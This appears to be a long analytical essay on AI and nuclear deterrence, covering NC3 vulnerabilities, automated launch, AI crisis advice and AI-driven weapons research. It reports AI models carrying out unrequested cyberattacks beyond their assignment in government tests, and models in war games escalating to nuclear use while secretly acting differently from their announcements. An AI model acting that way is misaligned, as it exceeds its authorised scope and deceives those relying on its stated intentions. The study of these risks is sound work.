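The same problem could arise in a war over Taiwan. American satellites that detect the heat of missile launches would warn of a nuclear attack on the United States, but they would also help American ships and bases defend themselves against conventional missiles. China might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, and American leaders would see that they had lost part of their nuclear warning system. China's nuclear forces face a similar risk. Its DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on DF-26 launchers could destroy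 some carrying nuclear warheads.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, and that the enemy would certainly disable a particular radar first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy would disable the radar for conventional reasons, losing it should raise the leader's estimate of a nuclear attack to about 9 per cent. In a severe crisis, where the leader already puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 10 per cent, the same loss raises it to about 53 per cent, which is above the 40 per cent threshold past which striking first looked better in the earlier example of two exposed forces.

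For a radar with no conventional use, the chance of a conventional attack on it might be only 0.1 per cent. Losing that radar should raise even the calm leader's estimate from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. An attack on an entangled system is therefore less alarming than one on a purely nuclear system, but far more likely. Separating the two kinds of forces would remove the enemy's main reason to attack the nuclear ones, though separate systems would cost more.

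Cyber operations make intentions even harder to judge. A government that finds an intruder in a military network may not know whether the intruder came to read messages or to sabotage the network later. If the network serves both conventional and nuclear forces, the government also may not know which of them the intruder was targeting.

### What NC3 does and how it could fail

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, has to detect an attack, inform the leader and carry the leader's order to the crews. The American system uses satellites to detect launches and radars to confirm them. Officers in command posts assess the warning and connect the president with military advisers. The president's order then travels by cable, satellite and radio to silos, bombers and submarines. Submarines can receive very low-frequency radio, but it penetrates only about 20 metres of seawater, so a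 deeper boat has to trail an antenna nearer the surface.

A few minutes can matter a great deal to a state that plans to launch on warning. Suppose enemy missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, detecting and checking them takes ten, and sending and carrying out the order takes five. The leader then has 15 minutes to decide. A cyberattack that delayed either the warning or the order by ten minutes would leave only five minutes. The delay would most endanger missiles in silos, bombers that had not taken off and missile trucks still in their garrisons. It would matter less for a submarine hidden at sea, which could carry out the order hours later.

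Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems have to deliver every genuine order and never deliver a false one. These aims conflict, because each extra check against a false order is another place where a genuine one can fail. Herbert Lin, a cyber security specialist at Stanford University, argues in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that officials keep asking for new functions, which make the systems more complex and give attackers more opportunities. Lin wants designers to accept simpler systems and keep nuclear functions separate from conventional ones.

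Ordinary faults have already interrupted the American nuclear command network. In October 2010 an equipment failure in Wyoming cut launch crews' normal contact with 50 missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them by other means. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2017 that the subsequent investigation had found the missiles vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack.

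Secrets can also leak without hacking. In May 2025 journalists from Germany and Denmark published findings from two million documents available on a public Russian defence ministry website. Liang reports that contractors were still posting sensitive material there, including blueprints of missile silos and bunkers, four years after the ministry created a more secure site. An attacker with software that could read millions of such documents quickly might learn a lot about how a base worked.

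### How fast AI cyber capability grew in 2026

AI systems became much better at cyber operations during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. In September it published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack without being asked, on targets outside its assignment. Such attacks reach victims through software they obtain from someone else. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent.

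In February, OpenAI treated a new model as "High" risk in cyber security for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it gave Astra its top rating, "Critical". Anthropic, another developer, disclosed in July that its models had accidentally broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests.

These tests show that AI can find and exploit weaknesses in ordinary software much better than it could a year earlier. None of them involved nuclear networks, so they did not measure how AI would perform against equipment that is unfamiliar, partly secret and disconnected from the internet.

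Governments already use cyber operations in war. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using them during its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026, though neither country had nuclear weapons.

### Why disabling NC3 would be hard

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear warheads use simple, old technology and have no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. They think the systems that transmit launch orders might be easier to attack. Parts of those systems are also old. In 2013 General Robert Kehler, then the commander of American nuclear forces, told senators that much of the network consisted of direct, hard-wired links, which outsiders would struggle to reach. The United States may lose some of that protection as it replaces old equipment with modern digital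 systems.

Isolation does not make a network completely safe. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges even though their control system was not connected to the internet. The United States and Israel reportedly tested it first on centrifuges of the same type. But an attacker could not easily build a copy of Russia's entire command network for such tests, because it would have to reproduce secret equipment, human procedures and backups. Testing an attack on the real network would risk discovery or a nuclear war.

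The attacker would also have to block every route an order could take. With a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent channels, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. If the channels shared software or equipment, the odds would be higher, which is a good reason to keep some of them old and different from the rest.

An attacker with secret access to a nuclear command network may lose it before wanting to use it. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the defender finds the intruder or closes the gap during routine work, the chance that access lasts two years is about 29 per cent. AI could help the defender search its own software for flaws, while the attacker may not even have a copy. But officials still have to repair and retest equipment that must never fail, so a known weakness may remain for months.

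### Retaliation without new orders

Britain prepares for the possibility that its missile submarines will receive no order. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the four submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister might instruct the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. The choice stays secret because officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A British submarine also needs no code from shore to fire its missiles. An attacker that cut all communications with London therefore could not be sure it had prevented retaliation unless it could also find the submarine.

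The Soviet Union built a different safeguard, called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting orders to the surviving missiles. According to most accounts, the officers had to make the final decision, although people often describe Perimeter as automatic. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed.

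These arrangements make an attack on NC3 less attractive but create other dangers. A submarine commander might mistake a long communications failure for the destruction of the country. Perimeter's officers would have to rely on sensors that a cyberattack might corrupt. Goldstein and Salib expect that fear of AI-assisted attacks could lead more states to build "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone regularly stops them. If such a system were fully automatic, a cyberattack that only blocked the stop signal could start a nuclear war.

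## AI advice and automation in nuclear crises

A fully automatic dead-hand system would retaliate without a human decision. Governments could also use AI in less extreme ways during a nuclear crisis, to judge whether a warning is genuine, prepare plans or advise a leader. They have more reason to want this help when time is short, but a hurried leader is also less likely to notice that the software is wrong.

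### Less time to decide

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an opinion article in AI Frontiers, argues that hypersonic gliders cut the time leaders have to check a warning and choose a response from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes or so to less than ten. Although these weapons are not much faster than intercontinental missiles, ground radars detect them later because they fly lower and can turn.

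That figure probably overstates the loss for a country whose warning satellites would detect the glider's launch. But satellites can't show where the glider will turn, so a leader might know early that something was coming and learn only in the last few minutes what it threatened.

Conventional war is also getting faster. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that a government might fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or let field commanders fire without further orders.

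In the earlier example of a missile attack, the leader had 15 minutes to decide. If the missiles arrived 15 minutes sooner, the leader would have none. Software that cut the time to check the warning from ten minutes to four would give the leader six more minutes, enough to consult a second sensor or telephone the other government.

The same six minutes could also make launch on warning look practical to a state that would otherwise have to build forces able to survive an attack. If flight times kept falling, the state could save more time only by removing people, first from checking the warning, then from choosing the response, and finally from ordering the launch.

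### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because the system was new, ground radars had detected nothing, and he thought the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

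Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the computer. That may be too strong, because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, and the radars would still have shown nothing. A machine instructed to fire on a satellite warning would have removed both safeguards.

Petrov's judgement depended on knowing how a real attack would probably begin, which the satellites could not provide. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm raises it to only about 0.1 per cent. If the chance on a day of severe crisis is one in 100, the same alarm raises it to about 91 per cent. Software could do this calculation, but somebody would have to supply the initial estimate of the chance of an attack. There are no records of past nuclear attacks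 to learn it from, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones.

AI might still make false alarms rarer. Even if they occurred on only one day in 10,000, about 99 in 100 alarms on ordinary days would be false. But crews would see so few false alarms that they might lose the habit of doubting the machine.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people monitoring instruments with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it. In Iraq in 2003, American crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a Patriot missile system that had misidentified the planes.

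### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Many leaders would want advice as well as a warning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how current AI systems reason about nuclear crises by having three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another in February 2026. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

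The models led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more severe, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

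At least one side crossed the threshold for using battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. That figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it includes every action further up the scale, including one that is only a threat of all-out attack. The percentages in the table cover the 14 sides each model played, and the wins exclude its game against itself.

| Model | Crossed the battlefield-use threshold | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
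|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened an already severe nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom deterred the opponent, which backed off after only a quarter of them.

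Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold for battlefield use of nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign shortly before the deadline, describing the strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. An accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

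If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The deadlines made waiting equivalent to defeat but did not give the models less time to think. The result therefore provides little evidence about hurried decisions. The models' position was closer to that of a declining state that expects its chances of winning to get worse.

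### From simulations to real crises

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. A real enemy with a secure second strike would probably retaliate and destroy the attacker's country.

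The instructions also pushed the models towards risk. They described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne counted reasoning about closing windows of opportunity as support for theories of preventive war, though the models may only have been following their instructions. No people played the same games for comparison.

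Earlier simulations also found a tendency to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run several imaginary countries at once. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date, and newer ones have also replaced the three Payne tested. According to Payne, another 2024 study found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

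The studies agree well enough to make escalation a reasonable worry, but they cannot show how likely it is that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, or that a leader would accept the advice. AI Frontiers argues that it is unlikely any leader would accept it, because politicians who would not let software choose a judge will not let it choose whether to start a nuclear war.

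That argument is persuasive about the final order but less so about the steps before it. A president who rejects a machine's advice may still rely on a software-written summary of enemy movements, or choose among options that software ranked. Payne's results are most useful as a warning to anyone testing such software, because an evaluator who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have wrongly thought it restrained.

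### Threats carried out by a computer

A government might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Putting a computer in charge could make the threat more believable, because fear would not prevent the launch. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can similarly throw out the steering wheel to show that he cannot swerve.

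In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when an AI system would carry it out automatically. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

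The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crossed Putin's line about 12 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the other version. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

A second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public, dropped the wording about who made the final decision. In a third, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament saw both of these milder versions. Schwartz and Horowitz report that all three experiments supported the idea to some extent, but call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), claimed an advantage for automated threats only "in a limited set of circumstances".

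Most participants would probably have taken the same position whichever threat they read. In the first experiment, support for using missiles or aircraft stayed between 42 and 47 per cent, which is not surprising even with a 12-point rise in the perceived danger. Each person might back down once the chance of a nuclear attack passed some personal limit. If those limits were spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent, a 12-point rise would change the minds of only about 12 people in 100.

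Real governments would also struggle to make the threat believable. The participants were told as fact that the system was on, but a real opponent might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) still think states may be tempted to build such systems, though they consider them incredibly dangerous. If a system gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and fired each time, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake in a 30-day crisis. The risk would probably be higher with NATO aircraft flying near the border.

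### Which states might automate

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to accept the risks of automatic launch depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after an attack. If its submarines could still fire hours later, automatic launch would add a risk of accidents for very little benefit. A state that expects to lose its leaders and missiles in the first few minutes may accept that risk. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted than the United States.

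The argument is plausible, but Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence to test it. A state's confidence that it could retaliate also depends on more than the size of its arsenal. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads but still built Perimeter, because it feared that an attack would kill the people who could order their use. Horowitz links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

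The type of government may matter too. Horowitz thinks a dictator who distrusts his officers might prefer software that can't disobey. AI Frontiers argues, however, that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up important decisions. Both could be right, since a dictator might automate the steps that follow his order but still give the order himself.

Horowitz also expects beliefs about military AI to change with experience:

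- Enthusiasm comes first, and people trust the software more than it deserves. This is when automation bias is most dangerous.
- Accidents and disappointments may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. Officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals similarly distrusted repeating rifles that already worked well.
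- With enough training and use, people's trust comes to match what the software can do.

It is unclear whether faster progress would make this process safer. Horowitz thinks it might, because reliable software would arrive sooner. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to adopt software that still has serious faults.

Crews need time to learn an AI system's weaknesses. If a new version arrived every few months, experience with the old version could mislead them about the new one. Rapid progress in sensors could also make a state less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike, which would increase its interest in automation while its crews were still learning. Slow military testing would help by keeping new software out of nuclear systems for years.

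### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

AI could also misread an opponent's intentions if its designers assumed that everyone means the same thing by deterrence. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West understand the term differently. Western theory usually treats deterrence as a threat that prevents an attack. Russia's "strategic deterrence" continues in both peace and war, and includes the use of force as well as threats. It also leaves more room for ambiguity and early escalation.

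Russia might therefore fire a single missile to persuade NATO to stop, and regard this as deterrence. Software trained on Western ideas might classify the launch as the first step in a larger attack and advise a response that Russia might then misread. A similar misreading occurred in Payne's games. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and described this as deliberate in its private reasoning, but GPT-5.2's reasoning attributed Claude's behaviour to poor judgement or a lack of control.

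Zatsepina argues from theory and makes no claims about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear systems. Human analysts also misread foreign governments, and a well-designed program might help by offering several explanations of the same move. The danger is greater if the program gives a single confident answer and the leader has only a few minutes to question it.

### How AI could help, and where it is in use

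Some researchers think AI could make nuclear crises safer. Software that compared satellite and radar data might have explained the 1983 alarm within seconds. AI could also let leaders practise for a crisis. Zatsepina replies that these benefits depend on conditions such as transparent software and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. These conditions seem too strict for early warning, since a country can reduce its own false alarms without trusting anyone. Its rival benefits too, because it is less likely to be attacked by mistake.

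Early-warning software is useful only if its sensors supply good data. An enemy might feed it false signals or hack it, and no peacetime test could fully reproduce a nuclear attack. Militaries would be sensible to use the software as an extra check and keep the officers who can overrule it.

Governments appear to be moving slowly on AI in nuclear operations. Nuclear forces have used simpler automation since the 1960s, but that is different from letting modern AI judge an attack. In 2026 the security analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, including on the cyber security of nuclear command networks. American law and pledges by several nuclear powers call for people to keep control of launch decisions.

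AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects published by China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about China's priorities, although the most secret projects might not appear in public requests. The article also argues that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war because most targets are large and chosen in advance. Cities and silos fit that description, but finding missile trucks requires much faster analysis.

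AI is already much more common in conventional war. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, where American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war. If the United States fought Russia or China this way, its president might have to judge the risk of nuclear attack from intelligence that AI had sorted and summarised.

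## AI that speeds up all weapons research at once

An AI system capable of research could work on every kind of weapon. It might improve missile guidance, satellite radar, underwater sensors and interceptors within the same few years. Earlier advances mostly came one at a time, so a country whose silos had become vulnerable could still rely on its submarines.

The earlier estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance that silos, trucks and submarines all become vulnerable was based on unrelated breakthroughs, each with a one-in-ten chance. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance of a boom in AI-driven research, and that each type of base has a 60 per cent chance of becoming vulnerable during a boom but only about a 4 per cent chance without one. Each type still has a one-in-ten chance overall, but the chance of losing all three rises to about 2 per cent, roughly twenty times the earlier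 estimate.

### A century of research in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, once it can do almost all the thinking that research requires. They expect it to reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available to run AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and engineers have been cutting the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability by a factor of about ten each year. Together these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. If AI researchers matched the combined output of human researchers this year and their number then grew 25-fold, total research effort would be about 13 times as large a year later.

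Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for the time and equipment that experiments need. In their cautious case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years, which is far more than enough. This case doesn't depend on a singularity, because it doesn't assume that AI speeds up its own improvement.

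The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the argument, because it is a guess rather than a measurement. The blogger pimpale, whose full name is Govind Pimpale, points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *s* of a project's time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

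1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If thinking takes 70 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only 3.3 times as fast. A century of progress would then take 30 years, no matter how many AI researchers there were.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress depends on the average across all fields, so leaps in mathematics and computer simulation can make up for slow work elsewhere. They also expect AI to choose experiments much better. Better-chosen experiments would help weapons research too, but leaps in mathematics would help it less, since they do not replace sea trials. Even a threefold acceleration would matter, because the improvement in submarine-launched warheads that took 32 years after 1985 would have taken about 11.

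### What AI had contributed by 2026

AI's clearest successes have come on problems that a computer can work on by itself. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compares three of them with earlier progress. At the pace of 1994 to 2016, programs that predict protein shapes would not have matched AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times as fast as conventional ones, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045. A third system identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, whereas researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

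These are large gains in single steps of research. Researchers still have to make each compound and test whether it is useful in a missile or a submarine. As Pimpale wrote in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), AI had made discoveries in mathematics and physics by June 2026, but its engineering abilities outside software were much less developed.

AI's overall effect on science is unknown. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found very few measurements of it and no sound way to project it. The paper notes that Microsoft aims to fit 250 years of chemistry into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories and so keep those theories for longer. Even a reliable count of discoveries would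 not show how much sooner a tested weapon reached the armed forces.

AI may help most where a computer can check an answer cheaply. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians spending a year, and perhaps a million dollars, to produce one long-shot idea for breaking a code. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, the AI's ideas would be better value even if each were only a millionth as likely to work as the human one.

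The same paper lists new ways of identifying underwater vehicles among the problems whose solutions are cheap to check. That seems too hopeful. Simulations could weed out many bad ideas, but a navy would have to test the rest at sea. If a trial cost a million dollars, testing a thousand ideas would cost a billion, even if thinking of them cost little.

### Pimpale's route to a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do, and suggests how AI-assisted research could help with each:

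- Prevent launch on warning. Submarines could fire missiles on low paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while cyberattacks confused the rival's warning systems.
- Find and destroy missile submarines. Radar and laser satellites would look for them, and underwater drones would follow them.
- Find and destroy missile trucks, using the same radar satellites.
- Destroy every silo with fast, accurate missiles.
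- Intercept whatever survived, using tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit.
- Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all. Accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

He argues that these projects have been too expensive, not physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several of these projects at once, while its rivals still paid the old prices for their countermeasures.

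His evidence for the fall in costs comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, including lawyers, finance and sales, made up 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent was the cost of making and launching what they sold, which combines engineers' time with materials and manual work.

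The price of components also includes a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing. Military products also need extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, so Pimpale expects even larger savings on them.

The fall in costs would then reverse the cost-exchange ratio. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the side building interceptors loses the race. In Pimpale's example, AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, and that side wins. But this is a hundredfold fall, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

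### How far costs could fall

Making cognitive work free would remove only that part of a weapon's cost. If cognitive work makes up 70 per cent of the cost and AI makes all of it free, the weapon still costs 30 per cent of what it did before. For the cost to fall tenfold, cognitive work would have to make up at least 90 per cent of it, or something else would have to get cheaper as well.

The two rocket companies' accounts lead to much the same conclusion. If AI eliminated all their spending on research and administration, including the test equipment and fuel that count as research, one company's costs would fall to about 51 per cent of their original level and the other's to about 31 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, AI would also have to remove roughly four-fifths of the first company's production costs and two-thirds of the second's. Some of that is possible, since production costs include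 engineers' time and expensive components like star trackers.

If AI cuts the cost of designing weapons, it saves less per unit when they are mass-produced. Suppose an interceptor costs $1 billion to design and $1 million to build. If a country builds 100, each costs $11 million, and free design would cut that to $1 million. If it builds 10,000, each costs $1.1 million, and free design would save only 9 per cent. Star trackers are expensive partly because companies make so few of them, but a country building huge constellations would spread the design costs over many units even without AI.

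The table shows how much the attacker would have to spend for each dollar the rival spent on more missiles. It uses the earlier figures of $70 million for a ground-based interceptor, four interceptors per target, $20 million for a missile and $100,000 for a decoy. In the last two rows, the attacker first destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles by firing two single-warhead missiles at each one.

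| What the attacker has to stop | At present costs | If its costs fall to 30% | If its costs fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every missile, no decoys | 14 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Every missile, with ten decoys each | 147 | 44 | 15 |
| The survivors of a first strike, no decoys | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The survivors of a first strike, with ten decoys each | 9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Even after a tenfold fall in the cost of missile defence, a country relying on it alone would still have to spend more than its rival. Combined with a first strike, missile defence becomes affordable much sooner, because the rival has to build 20 missiles for each one that survives the strike. Pimpale's conclusion could therefore be right even if his tenfold figure is too high. But the rival can counter this combination cheaply by adding decoys, or by launching on warning so that the first strike hits empty silos. The rival might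 also have AI that cuts its own costs, even if by less.

Manufacturing and launch capacity are another limit. On his blog, Pimpale suggests that a superpower's normal defence budget could cover about 100,000 orbiting interceptors. If each lasted five years, as the Congressional Budget Office assumed, the country would have to build and launch about 55 replacements a day. At the office's price of $22 million each, these would cost $440 billion a year, or $132 billion at 30 per cent of that price and $44 billion at 10 per cent. The United States could pay the lowest figure and perhaps the middle one, but would first need the factories, propellant and launch sites.

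### Machines that build machines

An earlier version of the argument avoided the factory problem. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the physicist Mark Gubrud considered molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products from individual molecules and could make copies of themselves. A country with this technology could expand its arsenal so fast that even a short head start might become a large military advantage. Gubrud worried that rivals would race to get the technology first and might be tempted to strike before they fell behind.

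Nobody has built such a manufacturing system, which is a reason to be cautious about arguments that rely on one. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think one is possible, and they describe a more familiar route to the same result. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, they could build more robots and factories, and industrial output might double every few years or even months. Production costs could then fall along with design costs, and the 30 per cent limit would no longer hold. But people would have to build the first robots and factories, so the change would start gradually and rivals could see it.

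### Aschenbrenner's claim of decisive superiority

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further than Pimpale. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, to do the work of a billion researchers and produce a century of military progress in under ten years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. Sensors would find the submarines and trucks that carry the rival's missiles, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

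At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which is Aschenbrenner's estimate of the technological gap in the Gulf War. Pimpale put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months in 2026, which would equal only about six years of ordinary progress at that pace. The lead could grow if AI helped to build better AI, or disappear if China stole the leader's methods. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself very quickly, but progress too fast for a rival to respond would amount to a singularity.

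He also says that no "godlike" advances are necessary, relying heavily on the Gulf War. One problem with the comparison is Biddle's argument that Iraqi mistakes magnified the coalition's advantage. A bigger problem is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could lose a few tanks or miss some missile launchers without losing a city, whereas an attacker that missed one Russian submarine might lose dozens of cities.

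A country that led in AI might still gain a great deal without disarming its rivals. Goldstein and Salib expect it to win more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposing sides without attacking each other. If China led, the United States could hardly threaten nuclear war to stop it from expanding in the South China Sea. Large conventional advantages could also create nuclear dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons might attack command centres and nuclear forces especially quickly, and that the victim might use military force to stop them.

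### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reply

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that better technology would give anyone enough confidence to attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they point out that a rival can counter advanced sensors with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires equally good AI. A country that knows others are watching its missile tests could also change how its decoys behave, so that an attacker's software trained on those tests would learn the wrong signs of a decoy.

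The attacker also could not rehearse, so its first full test would be the war. James Fearon makes the same point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI could improve the simulations, but nobody would have real data to show whether the simulations' forecasts had become more accurate or just more convincing.

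This objection is stronger for destroying weapons than for finding them. An intelligence agency could use software to predict where a truck would be the next day, then check with a satellite. After a thousand correct predictions, it would have good reason to trust the software in peacetime. It still wouldn't know whether the trucks would behave the same way in a crisis, or whether it had missed some of them.

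Armed forces would also need time to turn an invention into a usable weapon. In Fearon's example, a brilliant AI design for drone swarms would still need factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagreed with one another. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it. Slow institutions can also hurt the defender. Russia had three years' warning of drone attacks on its bombers but built no shelters.

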